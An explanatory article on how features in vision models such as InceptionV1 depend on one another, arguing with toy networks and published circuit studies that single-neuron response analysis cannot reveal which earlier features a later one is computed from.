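# How features in vision models depend on one another, and why single-neuron analysis cannot show it

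## The two questions and the terms needed to ask them

A deep vision model is a neural network that passes an image through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the image. Each layer computes new values from the values before it. The values in early layers track edges and patches of colour, later ones track curves and textures, and still later ones track wheels, dog heads and whole cars. A feature is a property of the image that the network tracks, and a detector is the part of the network that tracks it.

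Suppose a vision model has a wheel detector and a car detector. Does the model use the wheel detector to detect cars, or does it rely on something else, such as windows or the road underneath? If it also has a truck detector, do the car and truck detectors rely on the same earlier parts of the model, or did each develop separately during training? In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) put these questions more generally, writing that studying neurons one at a time leaves open "whether one feature is used to compute another" and "whether two features share a common backbone".

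Both questions are ambiguous because "used to compute" and "share" can each mean several things. A pair of detectors can satisfy one meaning of a term but not another.

### How a vision model computes a feature

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies the value of each neuron it takes input from in the previous layer by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on the input image. In InceptionV1, the network used in much of the early work, the function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

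Take an invented car neuron with three inputs. On some photograph the wheel input stands at 2, the window input at 1.5 and the fur input at 1. The weights are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, and the constant is −1:

ReLU(0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 − 1) = ReLU(1.0) = 1.0

The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. If the wheel input is set to zero, the sum drops to −0.6, so the car neuron outputs 0.

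InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same detectors at every position in the image. In this literature, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is one detector and its activations at all positions. A connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a 5 by 5 grid linking an early curve detector to a later one, with strong positive weights along the shape of the curve. Because weights can differ by position, a wheel at the bottom of a car neuron's field can contribute more to its activation than a wheel at the top.

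InceptionV1 classifies photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and its layers have names like mixed3b and mixed4c. Three other kinds of model also come up often. ResNet is a family of convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. CLIP pairs an image model with a text model. Each produces a list of numbers, and the dot product of the two lists measures how well a picture fits a caption.

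Transformers need one more term. The numbers for each patch form a running sum, the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between patches, and an MLP block, which transforms the numbers of each patch separately. All of them read from the stream and add their results back into it. In words, the equation that Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, start from is:

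stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A component in the second layer can feed one in the tenth directly, whereas in a plain convolutional network every layer in between would have to pass the value along.

### Features that do not sit in one neuron

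So far the wheel detector has been a single neuron, but a feature can also combine several neurons. Olah and colleagues define features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.6 times neuron A plus 0.8 times neuron B. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition. It defines a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal effect on it, so that turning the feature up or down changes the behaviour tied to the concept. The survey cautions that a direction that passes this test may be only one of several ways in which the model represents the concept. A car detector that does not use one wheel direction may therefore still use another.

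Directions are useful because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a hidden likeness between the three with feature visualisation, which optimises an artificial image until it activates the neuron strongly. The images for 4e:55 contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common pattern behind them.

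Polysemantic neurons make the wheel-and-car question harder to answer. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider them separately. Suppose a truck neuron has a large positive weight from 4e:55, which responds to both car fronts and cat legs. The network may be using car fronts to recognise trucks, but the weight alone cannot establish that, because it also multiplies the neuron's output for cat legs.

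Olah and colleagues found a fairly pure car neuron in mixed4c. In the next layer, the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this mixing of features superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. The general superposition hypothesis is that a layer represents many more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

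Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues say so of large language models, where researchers have studied it most, and note that the existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove it. They cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more features than neurons. There is also reason to expect single-neuron analysis to have trouble in transformers, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to analyze neurons individually. No operation in the residual stream does this, so a feature there may lie along any direction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks and therefore uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations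 as a few active features from a large learned set.

Superposition also means that we can't settle the question of the backbone by checking whether features share neurons. A car feature and a dog feature may occupy the same neurons and still be unrelated, because sharing neurons only tells us where the network stores them, not whether they come from the same computation.

### What "computed from" means

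A feature F is computed from a feature E if the calculation of F uses the value of E, so that changing E alone can change F. Two features have a shared backbone if both depend on the same earlier computation, beyond the general processing that nearly every feature uses. Without that exclusion, almost any two features would have a shared backbone, since practically everything in a convolutional network depends on the edge detectors of the first layer. The overlap beyond general processing is a matter of degree, and there is no natural threshold for how much is enough.

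The two relations are connected. If the model computes both its car feature and its truck feature from its wheel feature, the wheel feature is part of their shared backbone, provided that most other features don't depend on it. But the car and truck features can share a backbone without either being computed from the other. They may well be in the same layer, where neither is an input to the other.

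Several other relations are easily mistaken for "computed from". The most common is correlation. Olah and colleagues mention, when discussing how to compare different networks, that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. Photographs of dogs contain both fur and dog bodies, which is enough to make the two activations rise and fall together, whether or not either detector feeds the other. Weak correlation between neurons also doesn't show that they are uncoupled. *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022), a paper on recordings from living neurons, discusses the finding that a strongly coupled population can show only weak correlation between pairs.

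Resemblance between two features is also a poor guide to whether one depends on the other. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors in mixed3b that look alike but respond to different orientations. They are in the same layer, so none of them can be an input to the others. A wheel looks very little like a car, but the wheel detector is a natural candidate for an input to the car detector.

In a network that runs strictly forward, F can depend on E only if E comes earlier, but that order is far from enough to establish dependence. The residual replacement paper traced how a vision transformer recognises a Granny Smith apple and found features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8 and a feature specific to the Granny Smith in layer 9. Green comes before round, but this order alone does not show that the model works out roundness from greenness.

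A feature can also seem to be computed from an earlier one when it is only a copy of it. The Granny Smith feature of layer 9 stays in the residual stream up to the last layer. Changing it in layer 9 also changes its later copy, so the pair passes the test of changing one and watching the other, even though the model has computed nothing new in between. "Computed from" should be kept for two different features. In networks with residual connections this needs checking, because a strong link between layers may only be a value persisting. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that many of the features joined by important links had closely similar directions.

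### Direct and mediated dependence

A wheel detector might feed the car detector directly, or it might feed a detector for the lower half of vehicles, which in turn feeds the car detector. The car feature depends on the wheel feature either way, but in the second case the lower-half detector is a mediator. In a plain convolutional network, only neighbouring layers can connect directly, whereas the residual stream in a transformer lets any earlier component connect directly to any later one.

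The distinction affects what "changing E alone" means. If we change the wheel feature and let everything after it recompute, we measure its total effect on the car feature. If we instead hold all the intermediate features at their old values, we measure only the direct effect. The total effect can be zero even when the direct effect is not. For example, in a network with residual connections, the wheel feature might excite the car feature directly and also excite a bicycle feature that inhibits the car feature by the same amount. The car feature still takes the wheel feature as an input, and a picture that activates the wheel feature while something else suppresses the bicycle feature would show this.

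### Three readings of dependence

Even when two neurons are directly connected, "the car neuron depends on the wheel neuron" can be read as a structural, functional or causal claim.

On the structural reading, one feature depends on another if a weight connects them. The invented car neuron has a weight of 0.8 on its wheel input, so it depends on wheels even when the model isn't processing an image.

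The functional reading concerns what the connection does on a given set of images. On an image of a cat, the wheel and window inputs are 0 and the fur input is 3, so the sum is −2.5 and the car neuron outputs 0. Raising the wheel input to 1 brings the sum to −1.7, which ReLU also turns into 0. The weight is still there, but it makes no difference to the output on this image. Rajaram and colleagues chose a functional notion for their method, which looks for the features that influence the computation of other features on a chosen set of inputs. They contrast this with a purely structural notion based on weights.

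The causal reading requires changing the input and measuring the result. On the car photograph, setting the wheel input to zero takes the neuron from 1.0 to 0. This result can differ from a functional score, which is usually an estimate. A common estimate multiplies the input's activation by the slope of the output at that point. Here it gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while the actual drop is 1.0, because ReLU stops the output at zero. Causal results also depend on the size of the change. On the cat photograph, a wheel input of 1 did nothing, but a wheel input of 4 would give a sum of 0.7 and switch the car neuron on. A real photograph might never produce such strong wheel and fur inputs together, and the same concern applies to every intervention that pushes a network into an unusual state.

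Neuroscientists make nearly the same distinctions but use one term differently. For them, structural connectivity is anatomy, and effective connectivity is the causal influence of one element on another. Functional connectivity, as *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* defines it, is statistical dependence "without any commitment to how that connection was caused". Rajaram and colleagues use "functional connectivity" for something closer to the neuroscientists' effective connectivity, because their scores include the slope of a later neuron with respect to an earlier one, which correlation alone would not provide. A reader who assumes the neuroscientific meaning will think their claims are weaker than they are.

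In a vision model, as in the brain, one element can influence another only if a connection links them, directly or through other elements, and a connection may exist without being used. So if no path leads from one element to another, the first cannot influence the second, but the existence of a path is only weak evidence that it does.

### What researchers mean by a circuit

Most attempts to answer the two questions propose a circuit. Loosely, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of selected components (the nodes) and connections between them (the edges), that researchers claim produces a particular feature or behaviour. More precise definitions vary between authors.

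Olah and colleagues define a circuit's nodes as neurons or directions, and its edges as the weights between adjacent layers. Rajaram and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph that takes information from input features and constructs an intermediate representation, which later affects the output. In an older usage from language models, a circuit is whatever accounts for most of some observed behaviour. Rajaram and colleagues depart from that usage because some visual features do not correspond to any output of the model, and CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes, may have no output to start from. Under their definition, a model can have a wheel circuit even if "wheel" is not one of its outputs.

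Żukowska and colleagues start from the behaviour. For them a circuit is a subset of the model's edges, and it is faithful for a task if the model does nearly as well when its computation runs through those edges only. Write M(E) for performance with all edges and M(E_C) for performance with the circuit's edges. The condition is:

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

where ε is the loss one is willing to accept. If a model classifies zebras with 85% accuracy in full and 83% when restricted to the circuit, the circuit is faithful at a tolerance of two percentage points.

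These definitions address different questions. A faithful zebra circuit is a set of connections sufficient for recognising zebras. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, each of which may handle many features, so the circuit alone does not show whether the model computes "zebra" from "stripes". A sufficient circuit can also leave out connections the model uses. For example, if a model has two routes for recognising cars and either is enough, a small circuit can include only one of them, even though the model normally relies on both.

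Żukowska and colleagues argue, conversely, that circuits made of neurons show which components matter but not how information travels between them. This is slightly unfair to Rajaram and colleagues, whose method does score pairs of neurons in successive layers. But the method uses those scores to pick a set of neurons, and when the set includes two polysemantic neurons, it cannot show which of their meanings connects them.

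Circuits for features and circuits for behaviours differ partly in their target. The residual replacement paper builds its circuits backwards from a target, normally the model's score for a class. If the target is instead the activation of one internal feature, the same procedure finds the earlier features that contribute to it, which is much closer to the question about wheels and cars.

### Reasons for asking

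Rajaram and colleagues give three reasons for wanting answers. One is to understand how models reach decisions. A model that recognises cars from their wheels and one that recognises them from the road may score the same on a test set but disagree about a photograph of a car in a showroom.

They also want to know whether one capability relies on another. If the car, truck and bicycle features all depend on one wheel detector, damage to that detector harms all three, and a test of car recognition alone would not show the harm to bicycle recognition. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), a later paper on circuits in vision models, similarly aims to find the components that matter for a given task.

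The remaining reason is to trace unwanted behaviour to the computation that produces it, as when a classifier calls a husky a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Rajaram and colleagues want to be able to edit the set of features that the model uses for its decision. Such an edit requires answering both questions, first whether the wolf feature draws on the snow feature, and then what else draws on it. If the model also uses snow to recognise skis and sledges, deleting the snow feature will make it worse at recognising them, while cutting only the connection from snow to wolf may leave that ability intact.

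## What the responses of single neurons show

Researchers have to find a model's wolf and snow features before they can ask whether the wolf feature depends on the snow feature. They usually do this by taking one neuron at a time and working out which images activate it. This can provide very good evidence for a description such as "responds to snow", but it does not show which earlier neurons the model used to compute the activation.

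### How researchers study one neuron

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top twenty all show wheels, the neuron is probably related to wheels. But photographs contain many things at once. Many of the pictures that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve detectors show clocks, and someone who looked only at those might conclude that the neuron detects clocks. The top images also don't show what the neuron does at moderate activation, so careful studies sample images from the whole range of activations.

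Feature visualisation creates an image that activates a chosen neuron. A program starts with noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. Everything in the finished image is there because it increased the activation, so Olah and colleagues regard the method as establishing a causal link between the stimulus and the neuron. However, the image may not resemble anything real. For one dog head detector in InceptionV1, it has an impossible geometry. Olah and colleagues therefore pair it with photographs, which show how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus also activates it.

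A researcher can also draw synthetic images that vary one property and keep the rest fixed. A plot of the neuron's activation against that property is called a tuning curve, and neuroscientists have long studied vision in animals this way. For a curve detector, the property might be the orientation of an arc on a plain background. The activation peaks at one orientation and falls away on both sides. Because the drawings contain no clock faces, clock faces can't explain the neuron's response to them.

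This takes time, so several programs now name neurons automatically. Network Dissection, from 2017, uses photographs in which the pixels belonging to each concept, such as a wheel or a window, are labelled. It finds the regions where a neuron is highly active and measures their overlap with the regions for each concept. The score is intersection over union. If the active regions cover 40 squares of a grid, the wheel regions cover 50, and 30 squares belong to both, the score is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. The program names the neuron after the concept with the highest score, so it can only use concepts that somebody has labelled.

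MILAN instead trains a small text-generating network to write a free-form description of the images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect also needs no labelled pixels. It uses CLIP to estimate how well each photograph fits each word in a long list, then picks the word whose fit across the photographs best matches the neuron's activations.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula that covers most such methods. Let f(x) be the neuron's activation on image x, and let c(x) be the probability that x contains some concept. Labelling a neuron then means searching a set of concepts C for the best match:

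ĉ = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c)

where "sim" stands for intersection over union, correlation or another measure of similarity. No other neuron appears in the formula.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

The curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 are among the most closely studied neurons in any vision model. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

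1. Images optimised to activate the neurons reliably contain curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate them strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate them moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves that are slightly off orientation.
3. Drawn curves activate each neuron only near its expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
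4. When a photograph that activates one detector is rotated, that detector gradually stops firing and the one for the next orientation starts.
5. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a recognisable procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that take input from them respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. A version of the circuit with every weight set by hand, following this understanding of the procedure, behaves much like the original.

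For the first four arguments, a researcher only needs to choose images and record activations. This includes the fourth, which compares the responses of several neurons. The last three require examining the connections between neurons, so Olah and colleagues call them "circuit-based".

Curves in the image do cause these neurons to fire, and the four arguments from responses strongly support this. Olah and colleagues accept that even all seven arguments do not rule out a second stimulus, but it would have to be rare or produce weaker activations. The four arguments relate pixels to a neuron, so they do not show which other neurons it is computed from. They would hold equally well if the network built its curve detectors from earlier line detectors, from earlier and cruder curve detectors, or from something nobody has thought of. Olah and colleagues examined the weights to learn which it was.

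### Different wiring, identical responses

Someone might hope that more thorough recording would eventually close this gap. A very small network is enough to show that it cannot.

Let the input be a single number x, and let the first layer contain a neuron E and an exact duplicate E′:

E = ReLU(x)  
E′ = ReLU(x)

The second layer contains a neuron F. In network A, F takes its input from E, and in network B it takes its input from the duplicate:

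Network A: F = ReLU(E − 1)  
Network B: F = ReLU(E′ − 1)

To ask about a shared backbone as well, add a second neuron G to the second layer. It can also take its input from either neuron, as G = ReLU(E − 2) or G = ReLU(E′ − 2). With two choices for F and two for G, there are four possible networks. All four produce the same activations:

| x | E | E′ | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
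| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agreement holds for every x because E and E′ are always equal. But changing E alone can change F in network A but not in network B, so only A computes F from E. F and G share a backbone in the first layer only if both take input from the same neuron.

Therefore, no method that uses only responses can answer either question. Such a method receives the same data from all four networks, so it must return the same answer for all four, and that answer is wrong for some of them. This limit applies to top images, tuning curves and automatic names. It also applies to feature visualisation, which sends gradients back through the network but uses only the slope of the activation with respect to the input. In both A and B, this slope for F is 1 whenever x is above 1.

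Scores for automatically generated neuron names have the same limit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) says that most such names are meant to approximate the function from the input to a neuron's activation. It shows that nearly all existing scoring methods need only the neuron's activation on each image and whether the concept is present. E and E′ have identical activations on every image, so these methods must give any name the same score on both.

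The limit also applies when neurons are studied together. The table contains every neuron in the network, recorded together, and is still the same for all four networks. Correlations between neurons can be calculated from the table, so they cannot distinguish the networks either.

Now set E to zero and leave everything else alone. In network A, F becomes 0 for every input. In network B it keeps its values of 0, 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3, where F starts at 2 and G at 1, the four networks come apart like this:

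| F takes input from | G takes input from | F after setting E to 0 | G after setting E to 0 | Shared first-layer neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | 0 | 0 | E |
| E | E′ | 0 | 1 | none |
| E′ | E | 2 | 0 | none |
| E′ | E′ | 2 | 1 | E′ |

In the last row, neither F nor G changed, but both depend on E′. Two features can therefore survive the removal of one neuron without being independent. Testing whether they are independent would also require removing E′.

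### Objections to the toy networks

One could complain that E and E′ are the same feature stored twice. If so, both networks compute F from "x is positive", and they differ only in where they keep it. This is a fair point about the duplicates, but the argument works without them. Suppose G sits in a third layer, and a residual connection lets it take input either from F or directly from E. With F = ReLU(E − 1), these two versions of G always agree:

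G = ReLU(F − 1)  
G = ReLU(E − 2)

E, F and G are now three different features, active when x is above 0, 1 and 2 respectively. One network computes G from F, and the other computes G without using F. In both networks, G is 0, 0, 0 and 1 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and again no input distinguishes the two. Setting F to zero at x = 3 does distinguish them, because G drops to 0 in the first network and stays at 1 in the second.

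Exact coincidences of this kind are probably rare in a trained network. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found redundant neurons, but it uses "redundant" for neurons that contribute nothing to the network's decisions, not for exact copies of other neurons. If two networks agree on every possible image, a person can predict their outputs without knowing how their wiring differs, as long as nobody edits either one. The difference matters a great deal to a person who wants to stop the model from using E, because deleting E would work in network A and do nothing in network B.

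Near-duplicates are much more common than exact ones, and their values can differ without any editing. Suppose E is now a wheel feature and E′ a road feature, and cars are always on roads in the available photographs. For a street scene, E and E′ are both 3, and F, the car feature, is 2 in both networks. For a car in a showroom, E is 3 and E′ is 0. Network A still gives F = 2, but network B gives F = 0.

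Responses can therefore help with near-duplicates if someone finds or makes the right images. Some recent naming methods try to do this. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) collects images that resemble a neuron's top images but activate it only weakly, then uses a vision-language model to identify what the top images contain that the others lack. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove the named object from a photograph without changing the rest of the scene, then measures how far the activation drops. If removing the road from a street scene leaves the car neuron's activation unchanged, that is good evidence that the neuron isn't responding to the road.

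However, these tests identify only which property of the image matters, not which neuron carries it. A third neuron that responds to hubcaps would be active in nearly every photograph with a visible wheel, and the car neuron might take its input from the hubcap neuron instead of the wheel neuron. Editing the photograph changes the activity of both neurons together, just as changing x changes E and E′ together.

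Setting E to zero, which researchers call ablation, revealed the difference between the two networks through its effect on F. E itself is zero afterwards in both networks, so the measurement concerns a pair of neurons. Researchers often use ablation to study single neurons, and one could object that this experiment is single-neuron analysis because it changes only E. But if the term includes such experiments, it also covers the study of connections, and the disagreement is only about words.

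*Granular Concept Circuits* uses two scores to link neurons. The first is how far the response of a target neuron in the next layer falls when the source neuron is set to zero. For E and F at x = 3, the fall is 2 in network A and 0 in network B. The second is the share of the source's top images that are also among the target's top images. The top two of our four inputs are x = 2 and x = 3 for E, E′ and F, so this score is 1 in both networks. The method sensibly requires a link to pass both scores, but only the first distinguishes A from B.

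Ablating a neuron can show that it affects a model's output without showing how. Ji and colleagues removed neuron 39 of a ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes, and found that accuracy fell mostly for categories of cat. The neuron's top images could not have established this link to the output. Rajaram and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that some neurons activate strongly on particular images but have little effect on the output. But the fall in accuracy does not show which features lie between the eyes and the answer "tabby", or whether two categories of cat depend on the same ones.

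### How far to trust the names

Single-neuron analysis is still the best way to identify what each neuron responds to. A measured link between neuron 212 and neuron 87 tells us about wheels and cars only if we know that one neuron responds to wheels and the other to cars. If those names are wrong, a real link can still lead to a false conclusion. Recent tests suggest that many automatically generated names are imprecise.

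The most direct test comes from *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025). They took 100 random neurons from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, and used five methods to name the concept each neuron responds to. Paid raters then marked which images contained the named concept. Earlier studies had mostly shown raters the images that activated a neuron most. This study sampled from the whole ImageNet validation set, favouring informative images and then correcting for that preference. Each name's score was the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation, so a name that fully accounted for the activations would score 1.

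The best method averaged a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activation. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.16, and the other three scored about 0.12. Network Dissection and MILAN did not reach this stage because they had scored lower in an automated first round.

These figures probably understate the quality of the names somewhat. The raters made errors on about 13% of images, which matters when a concept is rare, and no single name can fit a polysemantic neuron. In the automated round, one method's score on the ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could combine several concepts, a little over four per neuron on average, but that is still far from a full description. Two methods in the crowdsourced round used large language models and did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect this is partly because these methods focus on the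 images that activate a neuron most strongly and produce names too specific to cover weaker activations.

Automatic names looked better before partly because of how people scored them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to pets, and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Showing raters the neuron's top images measures what share of those images fit the name, so "animal" gets full marks, as "pet" does. The reverse measure, the share of images fitting the name that activate the neuron, gives full marks to "dog". Intersection over union ranks the three names correctly, with 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

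Two checks test measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. One deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures tested passed, including correlation and intersection over union.

This affects how to read the results of Ji and colleagues, who feed each neuron's name to an image generator and count how often the resulting pictures activate that neuron. A picture counts if it pushes the neuron above the level that only 1% of ordinary test images reach. On a ResNet-50, names from Network Dissection succeed 45% of the time, names from MILAN 46%, and names from CLIP-Dissect 55% to 58%, depending on the word list. All of these are far above 1%, so the names clearly capture something about what activates the neurons. But the same kind of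 count gave "dog" a perfect score, and names that are too narrow do well on it. The 86% that Ji and colleagues report for their own method also needs some care, because they first discard neurons without a clear preference and then discard names that do badly on this same count. Without the second step, the figure is 73%.

There is also the matter of whether a name would survive a different set of test images. Yan and colleagues derive a bound on how far a similarity score measured on n images can be from its true value. If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, the bound is

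r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts and δ the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and a 5% risk, r is about 0.01, and the chosen concept is at most 2r worse than the best one available.

However, accuracy is one of the measures that failed both of the checks above. Most images neither contain a given concept nor activate a given neuron, and these images dominate the score. Another common measure is the probability that the neuron is more active on an image with the concept than on one without it. For this measure, the 2n in the formula becomes 2ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. If the concept appears in one image in a thousand, r rises to about 0.33. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1, so a bound that wide guarantees very little. The bound describes the worst case, and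 real errors may be much smaller.

Yan and colleagues also tested stability directly, by resampling the test images 100 times and renaming neurons of a ResNet-50 each time. Of the two methods they tried, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete names, while CLIP-Dissect gave a wider range of names, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". Stable names are not necessarily accurate, however, since Network Dissection's names fitted the activations less well in the automated round described earlier.

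*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) shows that a neuron's name can pass a test and still be doubtful. Of 64 neurons in one layer, 32 had names that counted as confirmed because at least 80% of new images of the named thing activated the neuron. For the neuron named "snowy mountain", 95% of snowy mountain images activated it, but so did 53% of the other images. If this neuron were an input to a wolf detector, that would not be enough to conclude that the model recognises wolves by the snow.

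## What the weights between layers show

The four toy networks have identical activations but different weights, so anyone who can read the weights can tell the networks apart without running any images through them.

The Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill from 2020 and 2021, applied this idea to InceptionV1. In one of the articles, *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. Researchers had often displayed the weights of the first layer, which make sense as pictures because they connect directly to the image's red, green and blue values. A weight deeper in the network can be interpreted only as well as the two neurons it connects. In the slides for his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his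 team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

### Reading a grid of weights

Suppose a wheel neuron feeds a car neuron through this invented 3 by 3 grid, with one weight for each relative position:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the wheel neuron's activation is 2 at the bottom left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere, it adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 to the car neuron's sum. The same activations in the top two corners would subtract 1.2. Wheels therefore count as evidence for a car when they are at the bottom and against one when they are at the top. A single score for the pair of neurons would hide this. For example, the average of the nine weights is only about 0.03, which looks like no connection.

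A neuron in a middle layer has hundreds of inputs, each with its own grid of weights. Voss and colleagues generally start from the neuron they want to explain and look at the inputs with the largest weights.

### Three circuits in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues found that the network builds the curve detectors in mixed3b mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an early curve detector to a mixed3b curve detector form a 5 by 5 grid. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, and the weights around it are zero or slightly negative. Activity in the early detector at each point along the curve therefore excites the mixed3b detector. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. When their orientations are similar but not equal, the positive weights are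 often larger on the side of the curve that fits the early detector better.

The weights also rotate with the orientation of the detector. The interpretation is therefore unlikely to rest on a coincidence in one grid, because the same coincidence would have to recur, rotated, across the whole family. The circuit also contains a simple case of shared computation. An early curve detector excites the full detector for its own orientation and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation, so two neurons that respond to opposite curves both depend on it.

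The car neuron in mixed4c is the closest real example of the question about wheels and cars. Its three strongest inputs in mixed4b detect wheels, windows and car bodies. Wheels excite it at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. To check this layout another way, Voss and colleagues treated the weights from all the input neurons at each position as one direction and used feature visualisation to make an image for it. The images broadly show windows above wheels. An automatic method later recovered the same three inputs from activations and gradients.

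InceptionV1's car neuron takes a wheel neuron as an input. A road detector could also be among its many weaker inputs, but this is unsettled.

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the network has two mirrored paths, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each path inhibits the other. Both paths then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". They were surprised that the network had not instead learned a much cruder design, in which a neuron responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

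The weights support the more careful design. A head excites the neurons for a head with a neck only when it is on the correct side of the neck. Where the paths join, the region of excitation extends from the centre in a different direction for each path, so the snout ends up at the same point either way. Recording the final neuron's activations could not have revealed this, because that neuron responds to both kinds of head.

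Olah's slides report that when the team removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals facing right. This supports the claim that later layers depend on the right-facing path, but it doesn't test whether the paths inhibit each other. Olah and colleagues mention that eyes, fur and other parts also reach the later head detectors by more direct routes.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

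The last of the seven arguments about curve detectors rests on a reconstruction by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) in *Curve Circuits*. They set the weights of an artificial network to follow the procedure they had found in InceptionV1, then compared the two networks on drawn curves. The hand-made neurons activated about as strongly as the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons in five layers, according to Olah, and a small Python program filled in the weights. The artificial network was less robust than InceptionV1 to colours and textures.

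Matching responses normally prove little about wiring, since networks A and B match perfectly and are wired differently. But the researchers based this copy on the original's weights, so the connections themselves were not in doubt. They might still have picked an attractive pattern out of thousands of weights that was too incomplete to detect anything, but the copy showed that the pattern was enough to detect drawn curves. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the real circuit has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Those weights may account for some of the robustness the copy lacks.

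### Weights between directions

When a feature is a combination of neurons, no single entry in the network's weights connects it to another feature, but one can be calculated. Let the row of numbers n₁ hold the share of each neuron in the earlier feature, and let n₂ do the same for the later feature. W is the matrix of weights, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. Olah and colleagues define the weight between the two features as

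n₁ W n₂ᵀ

where the raised T turns the row n₂ into a column, so that the product is a single number. Take two neurons in each layer, with weights of 0.8 and −0.2 from the first earlier neuron and 0.4 and 0.6 from the second. For n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and n₂ = (0.8, 0.6):

n₁W = (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.6) = (0.80, 0.36)

n₁Wn₂ᵀ = 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.856

If each feature is a single neuron, the formula gives the ordinary weight between the two neurons. A convolutional layer has one weight matrix for each relative position, so the result is again a grid.

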